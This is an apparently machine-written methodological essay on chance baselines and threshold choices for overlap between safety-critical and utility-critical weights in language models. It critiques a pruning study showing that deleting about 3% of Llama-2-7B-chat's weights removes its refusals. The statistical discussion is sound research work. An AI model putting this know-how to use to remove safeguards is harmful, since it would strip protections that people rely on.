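# Chance baselines and threshold choices when comparing sets of important parameters

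## What a top-k overlap measures and how much of it is chance

A top-k overlap measures how far two behaviours of a neural network depend on the same parts of that network. Researchers score every part's importance to each behaviour, take the k highest-scoring parts for each, and count the parts that appear in both sets. In AI safety research, the two behaviours are usually a language model's refusal of harmful requests ("safety") and its general ability to answer questions and follow instructions ("utility"). The count is hard to interpret by itself because two sets drawn at random from the same pool also have members in common. How many they share depends on the size of the sets, the size of the pool, and how the random draw is defined.

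### Weights and the blocks they belong to

A language model computes with a very large set of numbers called weights, which it learns in training. Most of them are in matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers (activations) into a list of outputs. Each output is the sum of all the inputs after each is multiplied by its own weight, and one row of the matrix holds all the weights for one output. The matrices are grouped into layers, which the model applies one after another. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier words in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each position separately. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has 32 layers. Each of its attention blocks has four matrices of 4096 by 4096 weights, and each MLP block has three larger ones.

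*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared safety and utility weights to explain why safety training is so easily undone by jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) and by fine-tuning on harmless data. Perhaps refusal depends on a small number of weights. Those weights are hard to isolate because refusing also requires ordinary competence. For example, a model asked for five steps to commit a fraud has to parse the request before it can recognise the fraud and decline. A plain list of weights that matter to refusals will therefore include many that matter to everything else the model does.

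If the two sets barely overlap, somebody with access to the weights could probably remove the refusals and keep a capable model. Heavy overlap makes that harder, and it also makes it harder to strengthen safety without affecting ability. Drawing either conclusion requires a standard for how much overlap counts as small or large.

Wei and colleagues call a single matrix entry a "neuron", while most other authors use the word for a whole output together with its row of weights. A model has thousands of times fewer neurons in the second sense.

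### Two importance scores

The two scores in most common use both come from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, started from the change in a network's loss (its error on some data) on deleting one connection. To measure that change directly takes a separate pass over the data for every weight, which is out of the question with millions of them. They therefore attached an imaginary switch to each weight, a factor c that is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent, and took the derivative of the loss with respect to c at c = 1. One forward and one backward pass give this derivative for all the weights together. By the chain rule it equals the weight times the ordinary gradient of the loss L, so the score is

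SNIP score = | w × ∂L/∂w |

Lee and colleagues then divided each score by the sum of all scores, which doesn't change the ranking, and kept the highest-scoring weights. They did this on untrained image classifiers, with a single batch of 100 or 128 images. Wei and colleagues applied the score to a trained chat model and defined the loss as the negative log-probability of a given response to a given prompt. They also took the absolute value for each example before averaging, rather than after. If removing a weight would raise the loss on one example and lower it by the same amount on another, the weight scores zero in the batch version and well above zero in the per-example version.

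Both versions take an absolute value, which removes the sign. A high SNIP score therefore means that the behaviour is sensitive to a weight, but the weight may work against the behaviour. The score also estimates the effect of deleting a weight by extrapolating linearly from a tiny change, which can be inaccurate where the loss curves sharply.

The other score, Wanda, contains no gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, define it as

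Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here x is the input that the weight multiplies, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens (word pieces) in a calibration dataset. The second factor matters because large language models have a few input features with values about 100 times the typical size. If an output has two inputs, a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 100 contributes 10, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 contributes 0.5. Pruning by weight size alone would delete the first weight, even though it contributes more. Wei and colleagues compute the norm over only the response tokens, not the prompt. The result estimates how much each weight moves the output of its own matrix while the model refuses or answers an ordinary question. It does not show whether that movement affects the decision to refuse.

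Both scores include the weight's size, which is the same for both behaviours, so two top-k sets can overlap because of weight size rather than anything specific to either behaviour.

After scoring the units, the researcher has to choose the selection group, which is the pool in which they are ranked. Sun and colleagues compare each weight only with the others in its row, because this worked better for language models than ranking over a whole layer, though it made no such difference for image classifiers. Wei and colleagues do the same, so their "top 5%" means the top 5% of every row. A set's selection fraction, written f below, is the share of units it contains, k out of N.

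### The overlap of two unrelated sets

Let the safety set have a members and the utility set b members, out of a pool of N, and let r be the number they share. The overlap fraction is r/a, the share of the safety set that also lies in the utility set. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union or IoU, is r/(a + b − r). For sets of equal size these two carry the same information. If o is the overlap fraction and J the Jaccard index, then

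J = o/(2 − o) and o = 2J/(1 + J)

The Jaccard index of two top-k sets is lower than the fraction of members they share, except when both are 0 or 1. Sets that share half their members have a Jaccard index of 0.33, and sets that share a tenth have one of 0.053. Two papers can therefore find the same overlap but report values that differ by almost a factor of two, if one uses the Jaccard index and the other uses the shared fraction.

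Now suppose that the two sets have nothing to do with each other. To say what overlap to expect, one needs a null model, a rule for generating sets with no special link between the behaviours. The simplest is the uniform null, in which every possible set of b units is equally likely. Fix the safety set. Each of its a members has a chance of b/N of being in the utility set, so the expected number of shared members is ab/N. The whole distribution of r is the hypergeometric distribution, the one for drawing b balls without replacement from an urn of N balls of which a are black:

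P(r) = C(a, r) × C(N − a, b − r) / C(N, b)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, adopt the same rule as their formal null model, in a field where the units are the input variables of a classifier.

If both sets select the same fraction f of the N parameters, a and b are both fN. The expected intersection is then f²N, and the expected overlap fraction is f. Putting f²N into the formula for the Jaccard index gives f²N/(2fN − f²N), which is f/(2 − f).

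| Selection fraction | Expected overlap fraction | Expected Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.053 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.111 |

The last column is slightly approximate, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves that the formula is exact when each unit enters each set independently with probability f. For sets of fixed size, the exact value is slightly higher. Nogueira and colleagues give it as a sum over the hypergeometric distribution. With 3 units out of 10, it is 0.201, while the formula gives 0.176. With millions of weights, the difference is in the eighth decimal place.

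A Jaccard index of 0.1 is therefore about twenty times the chance value at a cutoff of 1%, but slightly below the chance value at a cutoff of 20%. Ecologists have the same problem when they use the index to check whether two species live in the same places. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* describes two unrelated species across 100 sites, one present at 67 of them and the other at 65. Their Jaccard index centres near one half.

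Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, checked the baseline by sampling. They compared a network's largest weights with the directions in which its loss curves most, which are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). Their overlap measure reduces to the overlap fraction when both objects are sets of weights. They proved that its expected value for random subspaces is exactly k/D, where D is the number of parameters. For a digit classifier with 7,030 parameters, they also drew 10 random sets of k weights and measured each set's overlap with the Hessian directions at the start, middle and end of training. The overlaps were close to k/D for the random sets and generally well above it for the sets of largest weights. The formula can therefore replace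 sampling, at least where the sampling would have been uniform. The check doesn't address the harder question of whether uniform sampling is a fair model of two unrelated importance rankings.

### Correcting for chance

The obvious way to correct for chance is to divide the observed overlap by the overlap expected under a stated null model. An overlap fraction of 50% at a cutoff of 5%, for example, is ten times chance. This ratio is easy to explain, but its maximum depends on the cutoff. Identical sets at a cutoff of f have a ratio of 1/f, which is 100 at 1% and only 5 at 20%, so very large ratios are possible only for very small sets. Fernandez and colleagues report ratios above 1,000 for an image network with 11.7 million parameters, with the highest at small k. At k = 100, a ratio of 1,000 in that network would mean an overlap of less than 1%. They grant that the overlap may look small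 in absolute terms.

The ratio also depends on the index used. In the example of a 50% overlap at a 5% cutoff, it is 10 for overlap fractions and 13 for Jaccard indices.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), proposed a correction with a fixed ceiling. Her problem was that repeated runs of a procedure for choosing input variables returned different subsets, and she wanted to say how consistent the runs were. She required an index that rises with the size of the intersection, has bounds that do not depend on k or N, and stays constant for unrelated sets of any size. Her general form is

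(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The chance-corrected overlap is 0 when two sets of k units overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. If the sets are drawn from N units and share r of them, the intersection expected by chance is k²/N and the maximum is k, so the index is (r − k²/N)/(k − k²/N). This equals (o − f)/(1 − f), where o = r/k is the overlap fraction and f = k/N.

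Her worked example has 10 variables and two runs whose first three choices have two variables in common. Two random sets of three would share 0.9 variables on average, so the index is (2 − 0.9)/(3 − 0.9), or about 0.52. She also generated 10 random orderings of the variables and compared their first k entries for every k. Her index stayed around zero, while the Jaccard index rose steadily as the sets grew, even though any overlap was due to chance.

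When the cutoff is small, the index can fall only slightly below zero. It reaches −1 only for disjoint sets that each take up half the pool. At a cutoff of 5%, two sets with no members in common score −0.053. That is close to 0, the score expected from two unrelated rankings, so a corrected overlap near zero is poor evidence that a model keeps safety and utility apart.

Nogueira and colleagues examined 15 indices and proved which properties each one has. The Jaccard index has all of them except correction for chance. They also showed that, for sets of equal size, Kuncheva's index averaged over pairs is equal to Fleiss' kappa, a long-established measure of agreement between raters. They repeat a warning from earlier work that, with so many indices available, researchers may favour the one that makes their result look best, without any bad intent.

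The same overlap fraction can look quite different depending on the cutoff, f, and the measure used. With an overlap fraction of 50%, the ratio to chance is 10 at a 5% cutoff and 2.5 at a 20% cutoff. The corrected overlap falls from 0.47 to 0.38, while the Jaccard index is 0.33 at both cutoffs. The ratio is probably the better guide to how unusual an overlap is, and the corrected overlap to how much of the possible agreement is present. If a paper reports both the overlap fraction and f, readers can compute all three measures.

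### Sets of unequal size

A researcher can use different cutoffs for the two behaviours, but the indices then diverge. The intersection cannot be larger than the smaller set, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so the Jaccard index cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger.

Suppose the safety set holds 1% of the weights, the utility set holds 5%, and every safety weight is also a utility weight. The overlap is 100% of the safety set and 20% of the utility set. The Jaccard index is 0.2, which is the highest value possible for sets of these sizes but would look low to a reader used to a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio of the observed overlap to the overlap expected by chance is 20.

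Chance-corrected overlap can be extended to sets of different sizes in more than one way. One version, which Nogueira and colleagues list under Wald's name, uses the size of the smaller set as the maximum overlap, so the nested pair scores 1. They object that an index should reach its maximum only when the sets are identical. Their own index, a generalisation of Kuncheva's, gives the same pair about 0.31. Their objection makes sense when measuring how consistent a selection procedure is, because a run that returns extra variables has behaved differently. It is weaker when the question is whether any weights serve safety alone. A safety set wholly inside the utility set is then the extreme case, with no safety-only weights, and a score of 1 describes it well.

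### Why significance tests say little about weights

A 4096 by 4096 attention matrix has N = 16,777,216 weights, so with a cutoff of f = 5% for both behaviours, each top-k set holds about 839,000. Under the uniform null, the two sets share about 41,900 weights on average. The hypergeometric variance for two sets of equal size is very nearly N f²(1 − f)², which gives a standard deviation of about 195 weights.

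The standard deviation of the overlap, as a share of the set, is (1 − f)/√N. For this matrix it is 0.95/4096, or 0.023 percentage points. An observed overlap of 5.1% is therefore more than four standard deviations above the expected 5%, and a test against the uniform null would give a p-value below 1 in 100,000. But the excess is only about 840 shared weights in a set of 839,000, which is too small to be a meaningful link between safety and utility.

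The standard deviation shrinks as the pool grows, so even smaller departures from chance become statistically significant. The matrices in the layers of Llama-2-7B hold about 6.5 billion weights in total, and for a single ranking over all of them the standard deviation is about 0.001 percentage points. With a pool of only 1,000 units it would be 3 percentage points, and a significance test would be useful because an overlap of 8% could easily be luck. When the pool consists of billions of weights, the main alternative explanation is hardly ever luck but some feature of the scores or the network that systematically pushes both rankings the same way. Almost any such feature moves the overlap by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

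The standard deviation of 195 is too small because the uniform null treats the 16.8 million weights as separate draws. Under Wanda, all the weights in a column share the same input norm, so an unusually large input raises the ranking of every weight in its column. In the extreme case, both sets would consist of entire columns, and there would be only 4096 draws. The standard deviation of the overlap fraction would then be about 1.5 percentage points, more than sixty times its value under the uniform null. Actual Wanda sets lie somewhere between these extremes, so a tiny p-value from the hypergeometric formula can be wrong as well as uninformative.

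Correcting for chance can weaken one similarity finding and leave another almost unchanged. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, re-examined the claim that vision and language models represent the world more similarly as they grow. They shuffled the pairing between images and texts to estimate how similar unrelated representations would appear, then rescaled the observed scores against that baseline. For one widely used global measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours, whose chance level is k/(n − 1) with n inputs.

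Gröger and colleagues report the p-value and the effect size separately, which would also help when comparing weights. They also note that their guarantees hold only if the shuffled items are interchangeable, and that grouped items should be shuffled within their groups. Weights are grouped by row, matrix and layer, and when both top-k sets take more of their weights from the same layers, their expected overlap is higher than f even if the sets are unrelated within every layer. A stratified null accounts for this by fixing the number of selected weights in each layer or matrix and randomising only within it. A matched null also preserves another property of the selected weights, such as their magnitude. Either null usually gives a higher expected overlap than the uniform formula, so less of the observed overlap exceeds chance.

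## Safety and utility weights in Llama-2-7B-chat: the 5% comparison

Wei and colleagues compared the weights behind refusals (safety) with those behind ordinary answers (utility) in Llama-2-7B-chat. They took the 5% of weights that scored highest for each behaviour and found that the two sets overlapped less in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices. They concluded that safety and utility are more separate in the MLP layers.

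### The measurement

For the safety scores, Wei and colleagues gave the model 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection of such requests, and collected its refusals, which produced 7,220 prompt-response pairs. For the utility scores, they used a cleaned version of Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions with answers, and filtered out anything related to safety, which left 45,874 pairs. They computed each set of SNIP scores from a sample of 128 pairs, took the top-scoring 5% of weights in every matrix row for both behaviours, and calculated a Jaccard index for each matrix. The model has seven such matrices in each of its 32 layers, so this gave 224 indices.

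Each set includes about 205 weights from a row of 4,096. If the rankings were unrelated, the two sets would share about 10 of them, and the expected Jaccard index would be 0.026. Wei and colleagues do not report this baseline. It is the same for every matrix because each set takes 5% of every row, whatever the row's length. Unequal uniform baselines therefore cannot explain the gap between MLP and attention.

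The paper plots the 224 Jaccard indices and points out spikes in certain layers. A whole-model average can be calculated from another table in the paper, which gives the share of weights left after removing the utility set from the safety set. When each set contains 5% of the weights, 2.41% are left, so the other 2.59% are in both sets. The overlap fraction is therefore 0.52, and the Jaccard index is about 0.35, which is 13 to 14 times the uniform expectation. If the 2.41% is a share of all the model's parameters, including the input and output embeddings, which were not scored, the index is nearer 0.33.

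This average also limits how low the MLP overlap can be. About two thirds of the scored weights are in MLP matrices. Even if the two sets were identical in every attention matrix, they would have to share at least a quarter of their members in the MLP matrices to reach the overall figure, compared with 5% by chance. The MLP layers may separate safety from utility better than the attention layers do, but the two rankings are still clearly related there.

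The same table has results for other cutoffs with the same model and type of score, which show how much the overlap depends on the cutoff. The first two columns below are from the paper, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Cutoff for both sets | Safety weights outside the utility set, as a share of all weights | Overlap fraction | Jaccard index | Jaccard expected by chance | Overlap fraction, ratio to chance | Chance-corrected overlap |
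|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63% | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.005 | 37 | 0.36 |
| 4% | 2.03% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.020 | 12 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 2.41% | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.026 | 10 | 0.49 |
| 6% | 2.75% | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.031 | 9 | 0.51 |

As the threshold rises from 1% to 6%, the Jaccard index rises by more than half, while the ratio to chance falls to a quarter. For the same pair of sets, an author could report an overlap of 37 times chance to stress entanglement, or a Jaccard index of 0.23 to stress separation.

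### Why 5%

Wei and colleagues chose 5% because it was close to the best settings in a separate pruning search. In that search, they varied the two cutoffs between 0.1% and 90% to find a small set of weights whose deletion would end refusals with little loss of general ability. They also restricted the comparison to sets of less than 3% of the weights.

That cap helps explain why the best settings were near 5%. Equal cutoffs of 6% leave 2.75% of the weights, and if the trend in the table continues, equal cutoffs of 7% would leave slightly more than 3%. The search therefore excluded larger equal cutoffs before anyone looked at how the model behaved.

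The 5% cutoff also isn't neutral, because it came from a search that selected for separability. At 5%, the safety-only weights have a large effect on refusals and a modest one on other tasks. This probably matters little for the average overlap, since the values in the table change smoothly. The effect on the gap between MLP and attention is harder to judge, because the paper shows that gap only at 5%. The gap would be more convincing if it also appeared at 1% and 20%.

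### What ranking within rows removes

Ranking within rows takes out one common source of overlap and leaves two others. A weight in row i and column j multiplies input x_j and contributes to output i. By the chain rule, when the response is a single token, its SNIP score is

|w_ij| × |δ_i| × |x_j|

where δ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to output i. Every weight in the row has the same δ_i, so it cannot affect their order. Any other factor that multiplies a whole row, matrix or layer drops out in the same way. In a ranking over the whole model, rows whose outputs strongly affect the loss on any text would fill both top-k sets, and the overlap would be large for that reason alone.

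Both rankings still depend on the size of each weight and the size of its input. The inputs come from different texts, but the few very large input features are probably large for both refusals and ordinary answers. If so, weights in those columns will reach the top 5% of many rows in both rankings.

With longer responses, the gradient is a sum over tokens, with each token's inputs scaled by its own δ_i. The tokens that matter most will differ between a refusal and a recipe, so the score does contain information specific to the behaviour. But the uniform null assumes the two rankings are unrelated, even though both depend on the same weight sizes. An overlap well above 0.026 rules out that assumption, which nobody had reason to believe, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.35 overlap is related to safety and utility. A null model matched on weight size and input size could show this, but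 the paper doesn't include one.

Results on another model suggest that these shared factors can be strong. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) scored whole rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B by several methods and then deleted the 30% that each method ranked lowest. Its row version of Wanda gave almost the same ranking from 8 calibration texts as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.9998, but was a poor guide to which rows could be deleted safely. After the deletion, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was about 360,000, compared with 98 when the rows were chosen by integrated gradients, a gradient-based method. A ranking can therefore be almost perfectly reproducible for reasons that have little to do with how much the model depends on each row. SNIP uses gradients, so it may be less prone to this problem than Wanda.

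### What "3% of the weights" counts

The abstract of the paper puts the safety-critical regions at about 3% of the parameters. Wei and colleagues arrived at these regions by set difference: they took the top q of the safety ranking and removed every weight that was also in the top p of the utility ranking. What remains is the utility-isolated set. If o is again the overlap fraction, then

size of the utility-isolated set = q(1 − o)

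For two unrelated rankings, o equals p on average, so the expected size is q(1 − p). With both cutoffs at 5%, that is 4.75% of the weights. The observed size is 2.41%, about half that, because the top 5% of the two rankings overlap far more than they would by chance.

The set cannot be larger than q, however many weights matter for safety. If the safety and utility rankings were unrelated, the set would contain 0.99% of the weights with both cutoffs at 1%, 25% with both at 50%, and about 3% with cutoffs of 3.3% for safety and 9% for utility. The claim that "safety-critical weights make up 3% of the model" is therefore incomplete without p and q, and 3% is also the cap on the search here.

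Membership in the set also depends on a sharp cutoff. A weight that ranks just inside the top 5% for safety and just outside it for utility counts as a safety weight, although its two ranks are nearly equal. Because of sampling noise, even two samples of refusals would give slightly different rankings, which would move some weights across the cutoff. Subtracting one top-k set from the other would then leave some weights, none of them specific to either sample. The paper does not include this comparison, but safety sets from different safety datasets overlap only partly, so the remainder may be considerable.

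The small size of the set is more informative when combined with the deletion results. Deleting less than 3% of the weights ended most refusals, which supports the paper's claim that refusals are brittle and puts an upper limit on how many weights somebody would need to delete. Refusals could still depend on far more weights than that. When Wei and colleagues froze the highest-scoring safety weights and fine-tuned the rest on harmless data, the model still lost its refusals in most settings. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

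### What deleting the shared weights showed

The paper's best evidence that safety and utility share weights comes from deleting weights, and it needs no null model. Wei and colleagues measured general ability as the average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tasks, where the intact model scored 0.58. When they deleted the top safety weights, including those that were also utility weights, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tasks offer two answers and the other three usually offer four, so the model had lost essentially all the ability these tasks measure.

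The paper gives the cutoff for this test as 0.01. That is probably a fraction, meaning 1%, since 0.01% of a row of 4,096 weights is less than one weight. If so, the paper's table of cutoffs includes a close comparison. With both cutoffs at 1%, deleting only the 0.63% of weights outside the utility set gave an accuracy of 0.54. The drop from 0.54 to 0.35 would then come from deleting the other 0.37%, the weights in both sets. The number of deleted weights can't explain the drop, because accuracy fell below 0.5 only when about 10% of the weights were deleted at random. So the overlapping weights matter a great deal to general ability, as expected from their utility scores.

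The test is less informative about refusals. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response lacked certain stock refusal phrases, so nonsense also counted as a success. They acknowledge that deleting these weights can destroy the model's grammar along with its safety.

Deleting the utility-isolated set is a cleaner test, but it still lowers accuracy. With both cutoffs at 5%, accuracy was 0.51, about two thirds of the original margin over guessing. Deleting sets of under 1% lowered accuracy less, and the model then still refused most plainly worded harmful requests, though not adversarial ones.

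The comparison is missing a useful control, which would delete an equally large random set of weights from outside the utility set. Eswar and colleagues ran a similar control. Deleting their selected rows made models refuse more, while deleting random rows, with the same number in each layer, left refusal close to its original rate. The effect therefore depended on which rows they deleted and not only on the layers. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), deleting the highest-ranked weights raised the loss by more than the average of the matched random controls in 16 of 18 cases.

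### Why MLP matrices might overlap less

Wei and colleagues interpret the lower Jaccard indices in MLP matrices as a sign that knowledge about safety and utility is more differentiated there. As further support, they found the 100 directions that best reconstruct each matrix's outputs on refusals, then did the same for ordinary answers. The two resulting subspaces were also less similar in the MLP matrices.

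The chance level of this measure depends on the matrix. For random subspaces, the expected similarity is the number of directions divided by the number of outputs, the same k/D that Fernandez and colleagues proved for their overlap measure. This is 0.024 for the attention matrices, which have 4,096 outputs, and 0.009 for two of the three MLP matrices in each layer, which have 11,008. The difference is small, but it favours the finding. The two measurements also use the same model and the same kinds of text, so their agreement is weaker support than a replication on other data would be.

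The gap could also arise because weight size dominates the rankings more in attention matrices. Eswar and colleagues have indirect evidence for this from LLaMA-3.1-8B, where they compared three scores that use no gradients: weight magnitude, average activation and the row version of Wanda. At a 30% cutoff, the scores agreed much better on attention rows than on MLP rows, with average Jaccard indices of about 0.72 and 0.44. They attribute the high agreement to an obvious statistic of the attention weights. These scores used no safety data, so an attention-MLP gap can evidently appear without any difference between behaviours.

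However, the gap was smaller on Qwen3-8B, at 0.49 against 0.37, and the gradient-based and related attribution scores, which are more like SNIP, showed hardly any gap on either model. The study also ranked all rows in one pool, so the share of attention rows selected may not have been 30%, and some of the gap may reflect unequal chance levels. Shared weight statistics may have produced the gap in Llama-2-7B-chat, but this remains a conjecture.

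Noise could also explain the lower overlap between the MLP sets. If MLP scores varied more from sample to sample, these sets would overlap less even if the two behaviours used the same weights. The limited evidence available suggests the opposite. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits, the sets of connections that a search identifies as responsible for a task, across repeated draws of similar inputs. In all five sizes of the Pythia language model, the MLP parts of the circuits were more repeatable than the attention parts. The Jaccard indices were 0.93 for MLP and 0.70 for attention in the smallest model, and 0.46 and 0.32 in the largest. These results are for connections in other models, found by another method, so they don't establish whether SNIP scores are noisier in MLP matrices. Comparing the top-k sets from two separate samples of 128 AdvBench refusals would settle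 this, because their overlap would show how high the index can go in each type of matrix.

The texts may also be part of the cause. Refusals tend to be formulaic, while Alpaca answers cover many subjects. If MLP inputs depend more on subject and wording than attention inputs do, the MLP sets would differ for any two datasets this different. This is conjecture too, but one could test it by comparing ordinary answers with harmless text that is as formulaic as the refusals, such as polite apologies.

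Even if the difference in overlap is real, a low Jaccard index does not by itself show that two behaviours use separate mechanisms, because different weights can evidently have the same effect. Eswar and colleagues found that two attribution methods shared only a small fraction of their top rows, yet deleting either set made the model refuse more. Functional separation in the MLP layers is a reasonable hypothesis, but the 5% comparison gives little reason to prefer it to explanations based on shared statistics or differences in the text.

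### The same comparison at 10%

In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) applied the comparison to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text. They wanted to restore safety that pruning had damaged. They scored weights on 128 examples of harmful images with harmful instructions, which the model should refuse, and 128 examples of harmless images with harmless instructions. They then took the top 10% for each behaviour and computed a Jaccard index for each matrix, again without a chance baseline. The uniform expectation at 10% is 0.053, twice its value at 5%.

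Overlap in the attention matrices fell towards the middle layers and rose again in the later ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers contain more weights devoted to recognising harmful requests. They also found less overlap in the output matrix (O), which combines the attention heads' results, than in the query, key and value matrices (Q, K and V). These differences don't depend on the uniform baseline, because the cutoff was the same throughout.

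The importance scores depend on the inputs. Q, K and V all multiply the same input vector, so a few large features can raise the overlap in all three, while O receives the output of the attention heads. This could explain O's lower overlap without any reference to safety. If inputs are the cause, the last MLP matrix in each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, which also has its own input, should have a lower overlap than the two MLP matrices before it.

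The raw Jaccard indices for Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-VL don't show which model separates safety from utility better, because the cutoff is 5% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. Suppose both models had an index of 0.35. The two sets in each model would share 52% of their members, which is about 10.4 times chance for Llama and 5.2 times chance for Qwen. The chance-corrected overlap would be 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Qwen, and Qwen would need a Jaccard index of 0.37 to match Llama's corrected value. Qwen could not match Llama's ratio to chance, because that ratio cannot exceed 10 at a cutoff of 10%.

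Chance overlap becomes a severe problem at larger cutoffs. In one comparison in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, random sets of matching size had Jaccard indices of 0.75 to 0.77.

Even after correcting for chance, 5% and 10% are not fully comparable. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the corrected overlap rose from 0.36 to 0.51 as the cutoff went from 1% to 6%, so agreement between the two rankings varies with the cutoff. The selection groups may also differ. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within rows, whereas Li and colleagues describe their sets as belonging to a layer, and ranking over a whole layer would reintroduce differences in scale between rows. Li and colleagues also define three importance scores but do not state which one produced the overlaps. A fair comparison of the two models would use the same score, the same selection group and several shared cutoffs.

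## A constructed example: two tasks that share only the size of the weights

A constructed example with simple probability distributions shows roughly how much overlap the weight size in SNIP and Wanda scores can produce alone, and how that overlap changes with the cutoff.

### Extreme scores alone do not change the overlap

A top-k set depends only on the order of the scores. Taking the logarithm of every score, or raising every score to the tenth power, leaves the same k units at the top. Importance scores are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest, but this doesn't by itself affect the overlap. The top-k sets of two unrelated lists still overlap by f on average.

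Heavy tails matter if the extreme values come from a part of the score that both behaviours share, because the same units then rank highest for both. Ranking groups with different typical scores, such as layers, in a single list can also produce heavy tails, and the group with the largest scores then fills both sets.

The tail also determines how much of the total importance a top-k set holds. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) scored the entries of low-rank adapters, small matrices trained in place of a model's own weights. The top 0.05% of entries held about 8–15% of the total squared gradient, 160 to 300 times the share of a random set of that size. The overlap fraction doesn't reflect this because it counts every unit in a set equally, so two sets could share few members but most of their importance.

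### The shared factor and the task factors

Suppose that each unit's scores are products:

safety score = R × X

utility score = R × Y

R, the shared factor in the score, is the same for both behaviours. X and Y, the task factors, depend on whether the model is refusing or giving an ordinary answer.

Wanda scores have this form, where R is the weight's size and X and Y are the norms of its input on refusals and on ordinary answers. All the weights in a column have the same input, so they have the same ratio of safety score to utility score. A "safety-specific" weight under Wanda is therefore a fairly large weight in a column whose input is relatively strong during refusals. The score does not measure whether that particular weight does anything special for safety.

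For SNIP, R is again the weight's size, and the task factor is the size of the gradient. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that several other pruning scores for untrained networks are also products that include the weight's size.

Some inputs are large on almost any text, so R also includes the part of the input size that refusals and ordinary answers share, in addition to the size of the weight. This shared part can have a large effect. Suppose the weights in a row are normally distributed and nearly all their inputs have the same norm. The top 5% of Wanda scores then belong to weights more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. In a column with twice the usual input norm, the cutoff is only 0.98 standard deviations, and 33% of weights pass it. In a column with half the usual norm, about one weight in 11,000 passes.

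### Which factor has the heavier tail

As the cutoff shrinks towards zero, the overlap fraction approaches a limit called the coefficient of upper tail dependence. If the limit is positive, the most extreme values of the two scores tend to occur in the same units. If it is zero, they tend to occur in different units, even though the scores may be clearly related overall. *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth, 2018) derives this limit for products of the form R × X and R × Y. The paper was written with risks in finance, insurance and meteorology in mind, but the same mathematics applies here. Broadly, the extremes coincide when R has a heavier tail than the task factors X and Y, and they occur in different units when X and Y are independent and R has a much lighter tail than they do.

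Let the shared factor R have a Pareto distribution with tail index a, so that P(R > r) = r^(−a) for r > 1. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Let X and Y be independent exponential variables with mean 1, so that P(X > x) = e^(−x).

The two scores have the same distribution, so with equal cutoffs both sets have the same threshold t. A unit is in both sets if R × min(X, Y) is above t. The smaller of X and Y exceeds x with probability e^(−2x), so it has the same distribution as X/2. The probability of being in both sets is therefore P(R × X > 2t), which gives

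overlap fraction = P(R × X > 2t) / P(R × X > t)

This formula holds for any shared factor that is independent of the task factors. If R is constant, it gives e^(−t), which equals f, the chance value.

For a Pareto shared factor, the remaining step is Breiman's lemma, which Ho and Dombry (2017) state in *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution*. If R has a power-law tail with index a, and X is independent of R and not too heavy-tailed itself, then for large t

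P(R × X > t) ≈ E[X^a] × P(R > t)

where E[X^a] is the average of X^a. The product has the same kind of tail as R, so doubling the threshold divides the probability by 2^a. The overlap fraction tends to 2^(−a), which is 50% for a = 1 and 25% for a = 2. The limit is already a good guide at ordinary cutoffs. With a = 1, the exact overlap is 50.3% at a cutoff of 20% and 50.0% at 5%.

The shared units are also more important, on average, than the rest of the safety set. With a = 2 and a small cutoff, they make up a quarter of the set but hold 37.5% of its total safety score.

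**Heavy-tailed task factors.** Now let X and Y be independent Pareto variables with index 1, and let R be exponential with mean 1. For a given R below t, each score exceeds t with probability R/t, and both scores exceed t with probability (R/t)². Since R has mean 1 and R² has mean 2, averaging over R gives about 1/t for one score and 2/t² for both. The overlap fraction is the second probability divided by the first, or about 2/t. The cutoff f is about 1/t, so the overlap is about 2f, twice chance.

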